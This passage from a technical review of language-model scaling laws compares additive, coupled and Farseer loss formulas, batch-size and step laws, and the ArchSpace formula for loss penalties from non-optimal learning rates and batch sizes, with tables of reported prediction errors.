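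For example, suppose that at some fixed D the two terms containing N are 0.8·n^(−0.3) and −1.0·n^(−0.1), where n is the model size relative to the smallest model. Their sum falls until n is about 80 and then rises, so the rise would not appear in a sweep over a 50-fold range of sizes.

Ajroldi and colleagues considered this form, but found that fitting their data also required a negative G, so they switched to the coupled form. In that form, x + y always falls as N or D grows, as does any positive power of it, so the loss can never rise with model size.

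A sweep can reveal either kind of interaction only if it varies the number of tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) proves that, when D is proportional to N, a regression cannot separate the product term from the model and data terms. Similarly, if D = cN and α = β, the coupled form becomes E plus a constant times N^(−αk), so the data determine only the product αk. A sweep that trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter therefore cannot be used to choose between the additive and coupled forms, although either one can fit it well.

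### Farseer

The group behind Step Law took a more flexible approach in the second part of *Predictable Scale*. Li and colleagues trained about 1,000 models, using roughly 3 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, to build the large public grid. Their formula, Farseer, has the structure

L* = p(N) + q(N)·D^(−r(N)).

For any one model size, this formula is a floor plus a power law in data. The floor and the power law's multiplier and exponent all change with model size. Each has the form exp(s·N^t + v) with its own s, t and v, for nine coefficients in total.

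Li and colleagues found this structure by subtracting the losses of the same model at neighbouring values of D, which the grid spaces by factors of √2. The subtraction cancels everything that depends on N alone. On logarithmic axes, the differences fell on nearly straight lines, with an R² of 0.98, and the intercept and slope of each line gave q and r for that model size. They then tried several simple functions of N for the three parts and kept the ones with the smallest errors. The exponential form is therefore an empirical fit to the grid, with no theoretical derivation.

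Li and colleagues tested both formulas on six runs beyond the fitted range, including a model with 25.1 billion parameters. The average error in predicted loss was 0.50% for Farseer and 2.68% for the additive form. For a held-out model size of 6.4 billion parameters, the error fell from 0.60% to 0.06% when the largest model in the fit went from 1.9 billion to 5.4 billion parameters.

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted both forms to 117 models trained on source code, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters. Two of the Farseer authors also worked on this study, so it is not an independent test. They then trained three larger runs with equal compute:

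| Tokens per parameter | Measured loss | Farseer error | Additive error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2568 | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| 150 | 0.2538 | 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 424 | 0.2585 | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The additive prediction was too high all three times, as the residual pattern implies for runs with more compute than the fitted ones.

Farseer's flexibility has drawbacks. In the code fit, its floor p(N) keeps shrinking as N grows, so the formula implies an irreducible loss of zero. An exponential of this shape with a negative s goes to zero whatever the data look like at the scales in the sweep. The zero limit is therefore a property of the formula and weak evidence about code, though Luo and colleagues read it as a hint that scaling may have no performance ceiling. The nine coefficients are also hard to pin down. When Videau and colleagues refitted Farseer to the large grid, using the same optimizer as for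 the other forms, its average error on data budgets beyond the fitted range was 4.1%, compared with 2.0% for the additive form and 0.9% for the coupled form. They report that Farseer's own fitting procedure did not do significantly better overall, though it matched the coupled form on those data budgets.

### When the text repeats

All of these formulas treat every token as new. If a developer runs out of text and trains on it several times, D no longer measures how much information the model has seen. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, therefore separate D, the tokens processed, from U, the number of unique tokens:

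L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^g/U^d.

Here L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. The factor h/(1 + h) keeps the prediction between E and L₀. The first two terms of h are the familiar model and data terms. The third represents overfitting, which gets worse as the model grows relative to the amount of unique text. The formula has eight fitted coefficients and reduces to the additive form when h is small and unique text is plentiful.

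Bryant and Liu refitted it to five published grids of language-model runs, holding out the runs with the most compute, about a tenth of the total. On the 2022 data, its typical error was about 0.8%, against 1.5% for Farseer and 2.3% for the additive form. On the Farseer grid, the errors were 0.5%, 0.7% and 2.2%, in the same order. They did not test the coupled form, so there is no direct comparison with it.

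The formula for repeated text does well on grids where the text hardly repeats, probably because it contains an interaction of the right sign. The h/(1 + h) wrapper bends the surface in the same way as an exponent below one, but only slightly. At a loss of 2.5, with a floor of 1.5 and a 32,000-token vocabulary, it acts like a k of about 0.89. The overfitting term has a larger effect on the shape, because it is a product term with a positive coefficient and a positive power of N. This term gives the interaction the right sign, but it also makes the predicted loss eventually rise with model size, which Videau and colleagues objected to. The rise is correct when a model really is overfitting, but it has no such justification for training on fresh text, so a planner should check that it starts well beyond the planned model size.

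The additive form fits worse when training repeats the same text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters repeatedly on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, tuning the number of passes, the learning rate and the weight decay. The extra loss from having less unique text grew with model size, whereas the additive form assumes it is the same at every size. Their formula, SoftQ, couples the two inputs and has five coefficients, as the additive form does. It fitted and predicted better than the additive form on their runs and on a separate dataset. For a single pass over fresh text, these extensions add coefficients or assumptions that the sweep cannot test, and the coupled form is the simpler choice.

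### How the forms compare

The table collects the published comparisons. Errors are mean absolute percentage errors unless marked otherwise, and lower is better.

| Study | Runs predicted | Additive | Coupled | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Videau and colleagues | 112 highest-compute runs, Farseer grid | 2.34% | 0.60% | 0.80% |
| Videau and colleagues | 7 runs far outside the Farseer grid | 2.46% | 2.31% | 2.43% |
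| Videau and colleagues | 3 runs far outside their own grid | 5.17% | 0.70% | 3.98% |
| Videau and colleagues | largest models in the 2022 data | 1.16% | 1.28% | 1.23% |
| Ajroldi and colleagues | held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model, root-mean-square error in nats | 0.0174 | 0.0056 | not fitted |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.5 | lowest losses used in the fit | 0.48% | 0.13% | not fitted |
| Wang and colleagues, OLMo3 | lowest losses used in the fit | 0.62% | 0.11% | not fitted |
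| Li and colleagues | 6 runs outside the Farseer grid | 2.68% | not fitted | 0.50% |
| Luo and colleagues | 3 large code runs | 2.84% | not fitted | 0.70% |

The first row is the most useful test for planning. Videau and colleagues sorted the runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs with the most compute in each group and fitted each formula once to all the remaining runs. The coupled form cut the additive form's error by a factor of 3.9. Fitting a separate power law in compute to each group, L = E + A·C^(−a), is much simpler and came close, with an average error of 0.99%. In the groups with 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, its error was slightly lower than the coupled form's, at 0.77% against 0.88%. Someone who will only train at one ratio of tokens to parameters may not need a formula in N and D.

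The ArchSpace errors are measured on the same losses that Wang and colleagues used in the fits, so the coupled form, which has an extra coefficient, was bound to do at least about as well as the additive form. But it cuts the error by a factor of roughly four to six, which is more than one extra coefficient would normally achieve on 27 losses. At a loss of 3 nats, the additive form's 0.48% error is 0.014 nats, several times the seed noise in the small OpenEuroLLM models, and it follows a pattern that better measurements would not remove. The coupled form's 0.13% error is 0.004 nats, which is close to that noise. The OpenEuroLLM test, a short extrapolation to a held-out model, also favors the coupled form.

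Far from the data, the fitting method can matter more than the formula. The second row covers the seven runs furthest outside the Farseer grid, which have up to 25 billion parameters. On these runs the coupled form had an error of 2.31%, against 2.46% for the additive form, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated fits. Videau and colleagues then refitted the coefficients using differences between pairs of runs, so that the floor E cancelled out. This cut the additive form's error on the seven runs to 0.79%, below the 1.55% for the coupled form fitted in the same way. On their own grid, however, the additive form's error was still 3.67% after the change, against 0.41% for the coupled form.

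The code grid shows the same thing. Luo and colleagues report an average error of 1.03% for the additive form on the runs they fitted. Videau and colleagues, working from the same 117 runs, got 0.28% on held-out runs inside the grid. The two figures cover slightly different sets of runs, but a gap this large suggests that the first additive fit was not very good, and that some of Farseer's lead in that study came from being compared with a poor fit.

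The choice of formula matters most when the sweep uses little compute and covers the grid unevenly. Videau and colleagues fitted only the edges of each grid, with many token budgets for the smallest models and many model sizes at the shortest budgets, which took between a tenth and a fifth of the full grid's compute. On runs far outside the two grids, the coupled form had errors of 1.5% and 1.2%, while the additive form had errors of 9.8% and 14.6%. The additive form assumes that large models gain as much from data as small ones, and an edge-only sweep has no runs of large models at long budgets to correct this.

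It is reasonable to fit both forms to the same losses and plot the residuals against D, with small and large models in different colours. If the residuals for small and large models slope in opposite directions, the sweep supports the coupled form. If k comes out near 1 and the residuals look random, the extra coefficient is harmless but not very useful.

### Splitting a compute budget

The formula for L* also gives the best split of a compute budget C, by the condition stated at the start. With ND fixed at C/6, a 1% rise in N lowers the model term x by about α%, and the matching fall in D raises the data term y by about β%. In the additive form, the loss is lowest where these changes balance:

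αx = βy.

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives

N* = (α·a_N / (β·a_D))^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)),

and D* = C/(6N*). The best number of tokens per parameter is then

D*/N* = (β·a_D / (α·a_N))^(2/(α+β)) · (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β)).

With the refitted 2022 coefficients, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, ten times the compute calls for 3.26 times the parameters and 3.07 times the tokens. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant only if α = β. It is nearly constant here because the exponents fitted to the 2022 data are nearly equal, although people often attribute this to the additive form.

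Under the coupled form, the derivation is the same. A positive power of x + y is lowest where x + y is lowest, so k drops out and the condition is still αx = βy. Two things do change. The excess loss along the best path falls as C^(−kαβ/(α+β)), with an extra factor of k in the exponent. For the OpenEuroLLM fit this gives

L* = 1.030 + 60.894·C^(−0.084).

Letting k vary also changes the fitted values of α, β, a_N, a_D and the floor. Ajroldi and colleagues estimated a floor of 1.42 with the additive form and 1.03 with the coupled form. By the formula above, the loss would reach 1.42 at about 10^26 operations, whereas under the additive fit it would stay above 1.42 at any scale. Their largest fitted runs used about 2 × 10^21 operations, far too few to test either estimate of the floor.

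The new exponents also change how the best number of tokens per parameter, D*/N*, varies with compute. The table gives the exponent of C in D*/N* for each fit. An exponent of +0.17 means that with ten times the compute, the best number of tokens per parameter is about 1.5 times as large.

| Runs | Additive fit | Coupled fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 data, refitted | −0.03 | not available |
| OpenEuroLLM | +0.05 | +0.17 |
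| Farseer grid | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| Grid by Videau and colleagues | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| ArchSpace, Qwen3.5 | not available | +0.07 |
| ArchSpace, OLMo3 | not available | +0.10 |
| Code models | +0.24 | not available |

The sharpest disagreement is over the Farseer grid, where two formulas fitted to the same runs give opposite trends in the best ratio of tokens to parameters. Li and colleagues conclude from the Farseer formula that this ratio rises steadily with compute. Videau and colleagues find that it falls, and they support this with two estimates that assume no scaling law and give exponents of −0.14 and −0.15. These estimates are better evidence within the range of the grid, though both rely on the same runs. The disagreement grows quickly beyond that range. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the best ratio is about 380 tokens per parameter according to the additive fit, but 20 to 40 according to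 the coupled fit and the extrapolated estimates.

The best ratio of tokens to parameters is hard to determine because the loss barely depends on it near the optimum. For the one-billion-parameter example at the start, halving the tokens per parameter at the same compute raises the predicted loss by 0.008 nats, and doubling them raises it by 0.003. Among the three large code runs, the measured loss was lowest at 150 tokens per parameter, and only 1.2% higher at 20 and 1.9% higher at 424.

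## Splitting the data term into batch size and training steps

The formulas for L* treat the token count D as a single quantity, and the fit uses only losses from runs at the best batch size found. Runs at other batch sizes just help to find it. But D is B × K, so 20 billion tokens can mean 20,000 steps of a million tokens each or 200,000 steps of 100,000. A formula with separate inputs for batch size and steps can be fitted to runs at every batch size. It can also predict the loss when hardware forces a batch size that isn't the best.

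### The critical batch size

The usual starting point is an equation from McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, who asked how far a larger batch can speed up training. The gradient is an average over the batch, so its variance falls as 1/B. When the batch is small the gradient is mostly noise, and doubling the batch makes each step about twice as useful. When the batch is very large, two different batches give nearly the same gradient, and doubling it gains almost nothing. Averaged over a whole run, their model of this effect relates the steps and tokens needed to reach a given loss:

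(K/K_min − 1)(D/D_min − 1) = 1.

K_min is the number of steps needed with an enormous batch, and D_min is the number of tokens needed with a tiny one. Their ratio, B_crit = D_min/K_min, is the critical batch size. Substituting D = BK gives

D = D_min(1 + B/B_crit) and K = K_min(1 + B_crit/B).

A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes ranging from 20 images for a small image model to more than 10 million observations for agents playing the video game Dota 2. The critical batch size typically grew by a factor of ten or more during a single run.

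Kaplan and colleagues used the equation to remove the effect of batch size from their 2020 laws. They fitted the critical size as a function of the loss alone, B_crit ≈ 2 × 10^8 / L^4.76, which is about 1.1 million tokens at a loss of 3. Their batches held 524,288 tokens, so a run that reached that loss after 250,000 steps counted as about 82,000 minimum steps. They then fitted

L = (N_c/N)^0.077 + (K_c/K_min)^0.76,

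with K_c ≈ 2,100. Su and colleagues extended the method to predict the loss at any step and any batch size. With constants estimated on models of up to 60 million parameters, they predicted the loss curve of a 33-billion-parameter model closely after the warmup.

The equation works less well for choosing a batch size. It is equivalent to

K_min/K + D_min/D = 1,

and for a fixed D, more steps always shrink the first term. The smallest possible batch is therefore always the best, and *Power Lines* puts the theoretical optimum at one. Real sweeps find optima of hundreds of thousands or millions of tokens. The equation fits the large-batch side of the trade-off well, but the *Power Lines* fits got worse at very small batches.

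Optimization theory suggests that the optima in these sweeps arise partly because most recipes never retune momentum (the averaging of recent gradients). In plain gradient descent, a lower learning rate averages out the noise of small batches. Shulgin and colleagues note that the classical bounds for this method depend only on D once the learning rate is tuned, so no batch size above the smallest is preferred. AdamW and Muon normalise their updates, so a noisy gradient moves the parameters about as far as a clean one. With momentum held fixed, the bound Shulgin and colleagues derive for these optimizers has a noise floor of 1/√B that extra steps cannot remove. If momentum is retuned as D grows, this floor disappears, and any batch size that grows no faster than √D gives the same rate of improvement.

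Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the equation failed during training. They trained models of 122 million to 1 billion parameters with batches of 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens. At first the smaller batches reached any given loss with fewer tokens, but later the curves crossed and the larger batches needed fewer. All runs used a learning rate of 0.0006, which may have been too high for the smallest batches, so the crossing is weaker evidence than a sweep that retunes the rate would provide.

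### The three-term law

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, keeps the term for training steps but replaces the one for tokens with a term for batch size:

L = E + a_N N^(−α) + a_B B^(−β) + a_K K^(−γ).

Here γ is an exponent, unrelated to the effective number of hyperparameters. The batch term is the loss from noisy gradients, and the step term is the loss from stopping training early. The form follows the bound Shulgin and colleagues derived, in which both exponents are 1/2, but here the exponents are fitted to the data.

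For a fixed D, a larger batch lowers one term and raises the other. Substituting K = D/B, the part of the loss that depends on the batch is

a_B B^(−β) + a_K D^(−γ) B^γ.

Its slope is zero where β a_B B^(−β) = γ a_K D^(−γ) B^γ, which gives

B* = G·D^(γ/(β+γ)), with G = (β a_B / (γ a_K))^(1/(β+γ)).

N does not appear, so the best batch size is the same for small and large models. Both terms at B* are proportional to the same power of D, and the law becomes

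L* = E + a_N N^(−α) + a_D D^(−τ), with τ = βγ/(β+γ) and a_D = a_B G^(−β) + a_K G^γ.

This is the additive form. When both exponents are 1/2, the best batch size grows as D^0.5 and τ is 1/4, as in the theory.

The law also repairs the critical-batch equation. Suppose β = γ, and fix N and the target loss. Let B_min be the batch size at which the batch term alone would use up all the loss left over after E and the model term, and define K_min in the same way for the step term. Then (B/B_min)^(−β) + (K/K_min)^(−β) = 1, which rearranges to

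([K/K_min]^β − 1)([B/B_min]^β − 1) = 1.

Under this equation, a run can fail to reach the target because its batch is too small, no matter how long it trains. Von Rütte and colleagues had already proposed the equation in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* to describe their runs. Their exponent was between 0.1 and 0.2, and Schaipp's fit to ordinary language models gives 0.139 for the batch term and 0.182 for the step term.

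The match holds only at one target loss at a time. Under the three-term law with equal exponents, the best batch size grows as the square root of D, but in the diffusion runs it grew as D^0.82. B_min must therefore have risen faster than K_min as the target loss fell, which that law doesn't allow. Schaipp notes that the diffusion study fixes a target loss, whereas a developer more often fixes D. Zhou, Huang and colleagues show that the two problems are equivalent, so the best batch size is the same in both.

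### Fewer batch sizes per sweep

Schaipp fitted the law to the dense models in the Step Law sweep, which have 59 million to 1.07 billion parameters. For each combination of N, B and D, only the run with the best learning rate counted. The largest token budget at each model size served as a test, which left 246 data points for seven coefficients. The resulting best batch size was

B* = 0.667·D^0.566,

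against 0.58·D^0.571 for Step Law. At 100 billion tokens the two formulas give 1.12 and 1.11 million tokens.

Both formulas come from the same sweep, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it does show that the new law is stable when data are missing. Li and colleagues had fitted their formula directly to the best batch sizes, and Schaipp got nearly the same result from a direct fit to all the runs (an exponent of 0.584). Without the largest budgets, the exponent of the direct fit dropped to 0.468. The three-term law was also fitted without those budgets.

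Schaipp then kept only a few randomly chosen batch sizes for each pair of N and D, out of the five to ten in the full sweep.

| Batch sizes per pair | Data points | Three-term law | Direct fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 246 | 0.67·D^0.566 | 6.29·D^0.468 |
| three | 102 | 0.48·D^0.580 | 8.59·D^0.455 |
| two | 68 | 0.84·D^0.555 | 2,853·D^0.210 |
| one | 34 | 5.92·D^0.475 | 3.61·D^0.514 |

When fitted to only two batch sizes per pair of model and data budget (28% of the data points), the three-term law barely changed, while the direct fit failed. At 10 trillion tokens, the three-term law fitted to two sizes gives a best batch size of about 14 million tokens, and the direct fit gives 1.5 million. The direct fit has to treat the better of the two sizes as the optimum, even when the true optimum is far from both. The three-term law uses the difference between their losses, pooled across all models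 and budgets.

The direct fit's exponent is closer to Step Law's with one size per pair than with two. This can only be luck, since testing a single size can't show which size is best. The 0.210 figure may therefore overstate how badly a direct fit usually does with two sizes. The stability of the three-term law is the more useful result, but that law also fails with one size per pair, so at least two are needed.

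### Where the law goes wrong

The law predicts the best batch size better than it predicts the loss. On the Step Law runs, the fitted loss floor, E, was zero to ten decimal places, although text is not perfectly predictable. For a model with one billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the average coefficients give a loss of about 0.82 nats from model size, 0.71 from batch size and 0.54 from the number of steps, with nothing from E. Penalizing extreme values of E raised it to 0.73 but had little effect on the best batch size. E is hard to estimate in any scaling law, but the other coefficients also varied a lot between datasets.

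| | Step Law runs | OpenEuroLLM runs |
|---|---|---|
| Data points | 246 | 191 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| a_N | 12.6 | 180 |
| α (model size) | 0.132 | 0.292 |
| β (batch size) | 0.139 | 0.071 |
| γ (steps) | 0.182 | 0.156 |
| Exponent of B* in D | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Average error (nats) | 0.016 | 0.013 |

The exponent in the second-to-last row follows from the two above it. Schaipp calls the OpenEuroLLM scaling slightly steeper, but 0.69 is well above the 0.46 that Ajroldi and colleagues found from the best batch sizes in the same project's runs. With ten times as much data, the best batch size would be 4.9 times as large under the first exponent and 2.9 times as large under the second. The agreement with Step Law may therefore be partly coincidence.

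Schaipp suggests that differences in training recipes explain the inconsistency, since the OpenEuroLLM runs used a different AdamW setting for the larger models. The form of the law probably also contributes. Schaipp also fitted each model size separately, using only E, the batch term and the step term. On the Step Law runs, these fits imply that the best batch size grows as about D^0.77 for the two smallest models and D^0.47 for the three largest. On the OpenEuroLLM runs, the exponent is between 0.43 and 0.55 at every size, whereas the single law gives 0.69.

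The two smallest Step Law models have only 13 data points each to fit five coefficients, so their exponents are uncertain. The separate laws fitted the training runs better in both datasets. On the held-out budgets, the single law was slightly more accurate for Step Law and the separate laws were more accurate for OpenEuroLLM.

One likely cause is the coupling between model size and data, which the three-term law leaves out because it reduces to the additive form at the best batch size. The loss predictions are also off even within a single model size. For the 268-million-parameter model, the law predicted the best batch size well at every budget but mispredicted the loss at the smallest and largest budgets.

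The three-term law is also a poor guide to splitting a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Schaipp fitted the additive form directly to the best Step Law runs and got an exponent of 0.336 for D, whereas the three-term law implies τ = 0.079. With these average exponents, ten times the compute increases the best model size by a factor of 4.7 under the direct fit, but only 2.4 under the three-term law. The two curves for the best model size agree over only a small interval of compute. The direct fit isn't reliable either, because the Step Law models span a narrow range of sizes, but Schaipp advises against using the three-term law for this purpose.

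Schaipp also finds that the law reproduces Zhang and colleagues' earlier result on critical batch sizes. The curve of steps needed to reach a target loss against batch size hardly changes with N but changes a lot with D. Much of this agreement is built into the law, because its batch and step terms don't depend on N.

### How far the batch size can stray

A developer who can't use the best batch size wants to know how much a different one will raise the loss. The three-term law predicts the loss for any batch size, but its average error on the Step Law runs, 0.016 nats, is as large as the loss differences between batch sizes. Schaipp therefore uses only the law's shape, in two stages.

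The first stage fits a curve to the batch sizes tested at one pair of N and D:

L(B) = c + p·B^(−δ) + q·B^δ.

This is the three-term law at fixed N and D, with β and γ replaced by a single exponent δ. The minimum is at B* = (p/q)^(1/(2δ)), and the extra loss at any other batch size is

2√(pq)·(cosh(δ ln(B/B*)) − 1).

The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic axis, so halving the best batch size is as harmful as doubling it. Wang and colleagues use a term of the same shape in their loss formula.

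Schaipp then accepts any batch size whose extra loss is below the increase caused by training on only 95% of the tokens, so that it wastes at most 5% of the compute. By the refitted 2022 law, that increase is about 0.016 nats at 2 billion tokens and 0.004 at 100 billion. The second stage fits a power law in D to the lower and upper ends of the range of accepted batch sizes, so that a planner can extend them to longer runs. The fits predicted both ends well on three held-out token budgets per model size.

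As a rule of thumb, the tolerable range of batch sizes is about fourfold, which by symmetry runs from half the best batch size to twice it. The range narrows slightly as D grows in the Step Law runs and stays about the same for OpenEuroLLM. The original three-term law with the average Step Law coefficients predicts more narrowing, from about 5.5-fold at 2 billion tokens to 2.7-fold at 100 billion, but it is less accurate than the separate curves.

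The rule is only approximate. At 100 billion tokens the tolerance is about 0.004 nats, hardly more than the seed noise in the small OpenEuroLLM models. Each curve has only five to ten batch sizes for fitting four coefficients, so the ends of any single range are uncertain. One reason to fit a power law in D is to average out this uncertainty.

*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports a wider range of tolerable batch sizes. It describes a sweep of one model on 10.4 billion tokens, with the learning rate retuned at each batch size. The lowest loss varied by only 0.001 nats for batches between 256,000 and 1 million tokens, and by 0.004 nats for batches between 256,000 and 2 million. The tolerance under Schaipp's method would be about 0.009 nats at that budget, so the whole eightfold range was acceptable. The study used a different optimizer,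 which may explain the wider range.

Some researchers skip the batch-size sweep and stay below a critical size taken from earlier work. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used the formula of Zhang and colleagues, 22.91·D^0.47, for runs on 1 to 152 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues define the critical size as the one that needs 20% more tokens than the minimum, which is stricter than the doubling in the 2018 equation. The 2025 study took 80% of the formula's value and rounded down to a power of two. For 100 billion tokens this gives a batch of 2.1 million tokens, almost twice the best size by Schaipp's fit and near the top of the fourfold range. The shortcut probably does little harm, but it tends towards large batches, and using it at every scale could tilt a fitted law slightly.

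Going well beyond the range can still make sense when time matters more than compute. The critical-batch equation is better for that case because it describes large batches well. *Power Lines* reports that the critical batch size grows as about D^0.46 and depends on the amount of data, not on the loss as Kaplan and colleagues had assumed. Models trained on more text can therefore use larger batches efficiently. In the *Power Lines* runs with large batches, 266-million-parameter models trained on 80 tokens per parameter were more efficient than 610-million-parameter models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, in both compute and training time.

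### The learning rate still needs a sweep

The reduction to 28% is in the number of data points, and each point is the best of several runs at different learning rates. Schaipp's Step Law data contained roughly 3,000 runs before this selection. The reduced sweep would still need 544 runs, with two batch sizes for each of the 34 pairs of N and D and the eight learning rates of the main Step Law grid. The two-stage method for the tolerable range doesn't reduce the number of batch sizes either, because each curve needs a fairly fine sweep of them.

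Skipping the learning-rate search would make the fit worse, because a single rate would suit some batch sizes better than others and the difference would look like an effect of batch size. A planner could search only two or three rates around a predicted value, but any prediction error that varies with batch size would then affect the fitted exponents. Schaipp proposes adding the learning rate to the law as an input, perhaps guided by the theory of Shulgin and colleagues, but doubts that more terms would make the coefficients agree between datasets.

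## Modelling the loss when learning rate and batch size are not at their best

Schaipp's three-term law covers any batch size but applies only at the best learning rate for each one. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, model training as noisy gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss and predict the loss from model size, batch size and number of steps. Their equations include a learning rate, but the other coefficients can offset any change in it, so the fitted formula can't predict the effect of raising it.

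Wang and colleagues keep the learning rate η and batch size B as inputs in the two-part formula L = L*(F, D) + ΔL(F, D, η, B), where ΔL is the extra loss when η and B are not at their best values. For L* they use the coupled form, with F in place of N.

Ajroldi and colleagues get similar information by fitting a separate quadratic surface at each pair of model size and token budget. With six coefficients per surface, the 27 pairs in the ArchSpace sweep of Qwen3.5 would take 162 coefficients, while ΔL has ten for all the pairs together. The separate surfaces also give no prediction for a pair that nobody ran.

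### The ArchSpace formula for ΔL

At any F and D, ΔL depends on the best learning rate η*, the best batch size B* and a curvature h, which sets how steeply the loss rises away from them. Wang and colleagues model each of these as a power law in F and D. They also fit a constant ρ for how sensitive the loss is to batch size relative to learning rate. The power laws for η* and B* are the ArchSpace formulas compared earlier with other published formulas.

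| | Qwen3.5 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| h | 17.9·F^(−0.075)·D^(−0.242) | 14.0·F^(−0.097)·D^(−0.203) |
| ρ | 1.16 | 1.15 |

Let u = ln(η/η*) and v = ln(B/B*) be the distances from the best settings on a logarithmic scale. Then

ΔL = 2h·[cosh(u − v/2) − 1] + 2hρ·[cosh(v) − 1].

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh(x) = (e^x + e^(−x))/2, equals one at x = 0 and rises equally on both sides. If r is the ratio of a setting to its best value, cosh(ln r) is (r + 1/r)/2, so being off by a factor of two gives 1.25 and being off by a factor of four gives 2.125.

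The term containing u is the cost of a wrong learning rate for the batch size in use. It disappears when u = v/2, which means

η = η*·√(B/B*).

This is the best learning rate for a given batch size, and the 1/2 in v/2 is the slope of its log against the log of the batch size. If the batch is four times the ideal size, the learning rate should double. The other term is the extra loss from a batch size that isn't ideal, which remains even after the learning rate is adjusted to it.

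Close to the optimum, 2(cosh x − 1) is almost exactly x², so ΔL is approximately h·[(u − v/2)² + ρv²], a tilted bowl like the ones in the noisy quadratic model. Further out, the cosh curve climbs faster than the bowl. When the learning rate is wrong by a factor of four, the added loss is 17% larger under the cosh form than under the quadratic, and at a factor of ten it is 53% larger.

### The theory behind the shape

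Wang and colleagues took the shape from Q = a₁B/(Dη) + a₂/√B + a₃η, the quantity that Shulgin and colleagues derived from optimization theory. At the best learning rate for a given batch size, the first and third terms each equal √(a₁a₃B/D). Multiplying the learning rate by r divides one of them by r and multiplies the other by r, so their sum becomes √(a₁a₃B/D)·(r + 1/r). The increase over the minimum is therefore

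2√(a₁a₃B/D)·[cosh(ln r) − 1].

With the learning rate retuned at every batch size, the two remaining parts of Q are equal at B*, and the same algebra produces another cosh. With h_Q = a₃η*, the complete result is

Q − Q* = 2h_Q·√(B/B*)·[cosh(u − v/2) − 1] + 4h_Q·[cosh(v/2) − 1].

This expression is exact for Q. Wang and colleagues simplified it by dropping the factor √(B/B*), so that the loss is equally sensitive to the learning rate at every batch size. They also replaced 4[cosh(v/2) − 1] with 2ρ[cosh(v) − 1] and fitted ρ to the data. With ρ = 1/2, the two versions agree near the optimum. The fitted values of ρ are more than twice as large, so a wrong batch size raises the loss more, relative to a wrong learning rate, than the theory implies.

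Applying this theory to validation loss is heuristic, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The theory can't be used to estimate the size of the penalty. Doubling the learning rate adds 12.5% to the minimum in Q, but in the fitted formula it adds only about 0.6% to the loss above the floor for a model of 1.8 billion parameters. The prediction that h_Q shrinks as D^(−0.25) for a fixed model does hold up well, as the fitted exponents of h in D are −0.242 and −0.203.

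The slope of 1/2 is less certain, since the free fit for Qwen3.5 and the OpenEuroLLM surfaces both gave about 0.8. Shulgin and colleagues also ran a small experiment, training a 160-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens at constant learning rates. The best rate rose from 0.001 at a batch size of 32 to 0.003 at 128 and 0.01 at 512, which gives a slope of about 0.8. This estimate is rough because the tested rates were about a factor of three apart, but it is closer to the free Qwen3.5 fit than to the theory.

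Wang and colleagues kept the slope at 1/2 because fitting it barely changed the loss error and made the predicted learning rates worse for Qwen3.5. The choice matters little unless the batch size is far from its best value. In the example below, where the batch is four times the ideal size, the best learning rate triples if the slope is 0.8 and doubles if it is 0.5. If 0.8 is right, doubling the learning rate instead of tripling it raises the loss by about 0.002 nats.

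### Why L* comes first

Wang and colleagues first fit the six coefficients of L* to the lowest loss at each pair of model size and budget. They then hold L* fixed and fit the ten coefficients of ΔL to all the runs, up to 20 per pair (four learning rates at each of five batch sizes).

Fitting all 16 coefficients at once can distort L*. Each pair contributes one lowest loss and as many as 19 others, so the regression can shift L* away from the minima to compensate for a ΔL with slightly the wrong shape. Wang and colleagues tested this with a quadratic ΔL. Compared with the two-stage fit, the joint fit reduced the average error over all runs only from 0.28% to 0.27% for Qwen3.5 and from 0.31% to 0.29% for OLMo3, but it raised the error of L* at the lowest losses from 0.13% to 0.16% for Qwen3.5 and from 0.11% to 0.24% for OLMo3. They kept the two stages because a distorted L* would give the wrong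 split of compute between model and data, although neither method was consistently better on runs outside the sweep.

Freezing L* also makes the full formula less accurate than L* alone at the lowest losses. ΔL can't be negative, so whenever the best measured run is not exactly at the predicted optimum, the full formula adds a penalty to a loss that L* already matched. Including ΔL raises the error at the lowest losses from 0.13% to 0.22% for Qwen3.5 and from 0.11% to 0.17% for OLMo3.

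Over all runs in the sweep, the full formula has a MAPE of 0.25% for Qwen3.5 and 0.27% for OLMo3. The error is below 0.80% and 0.69% respectively for 95% of runs. Wang and colleagues compared four versions of ΔL, all with the same frozen L*.

| Form of ΔL | Coefficients, including L* | Qwen3.5 error | OLMo3 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact shape of Q | 15 | 0.46% | 0.53% |
| quadratic in the logarithms, free slope | 17 | 0.28% | 0.31% |
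| cosh, free slope | 17 | 0.25% | 0.27% |
| cosh, slope fixed at 1/2 | 16 | 0.25% | 0.27% |

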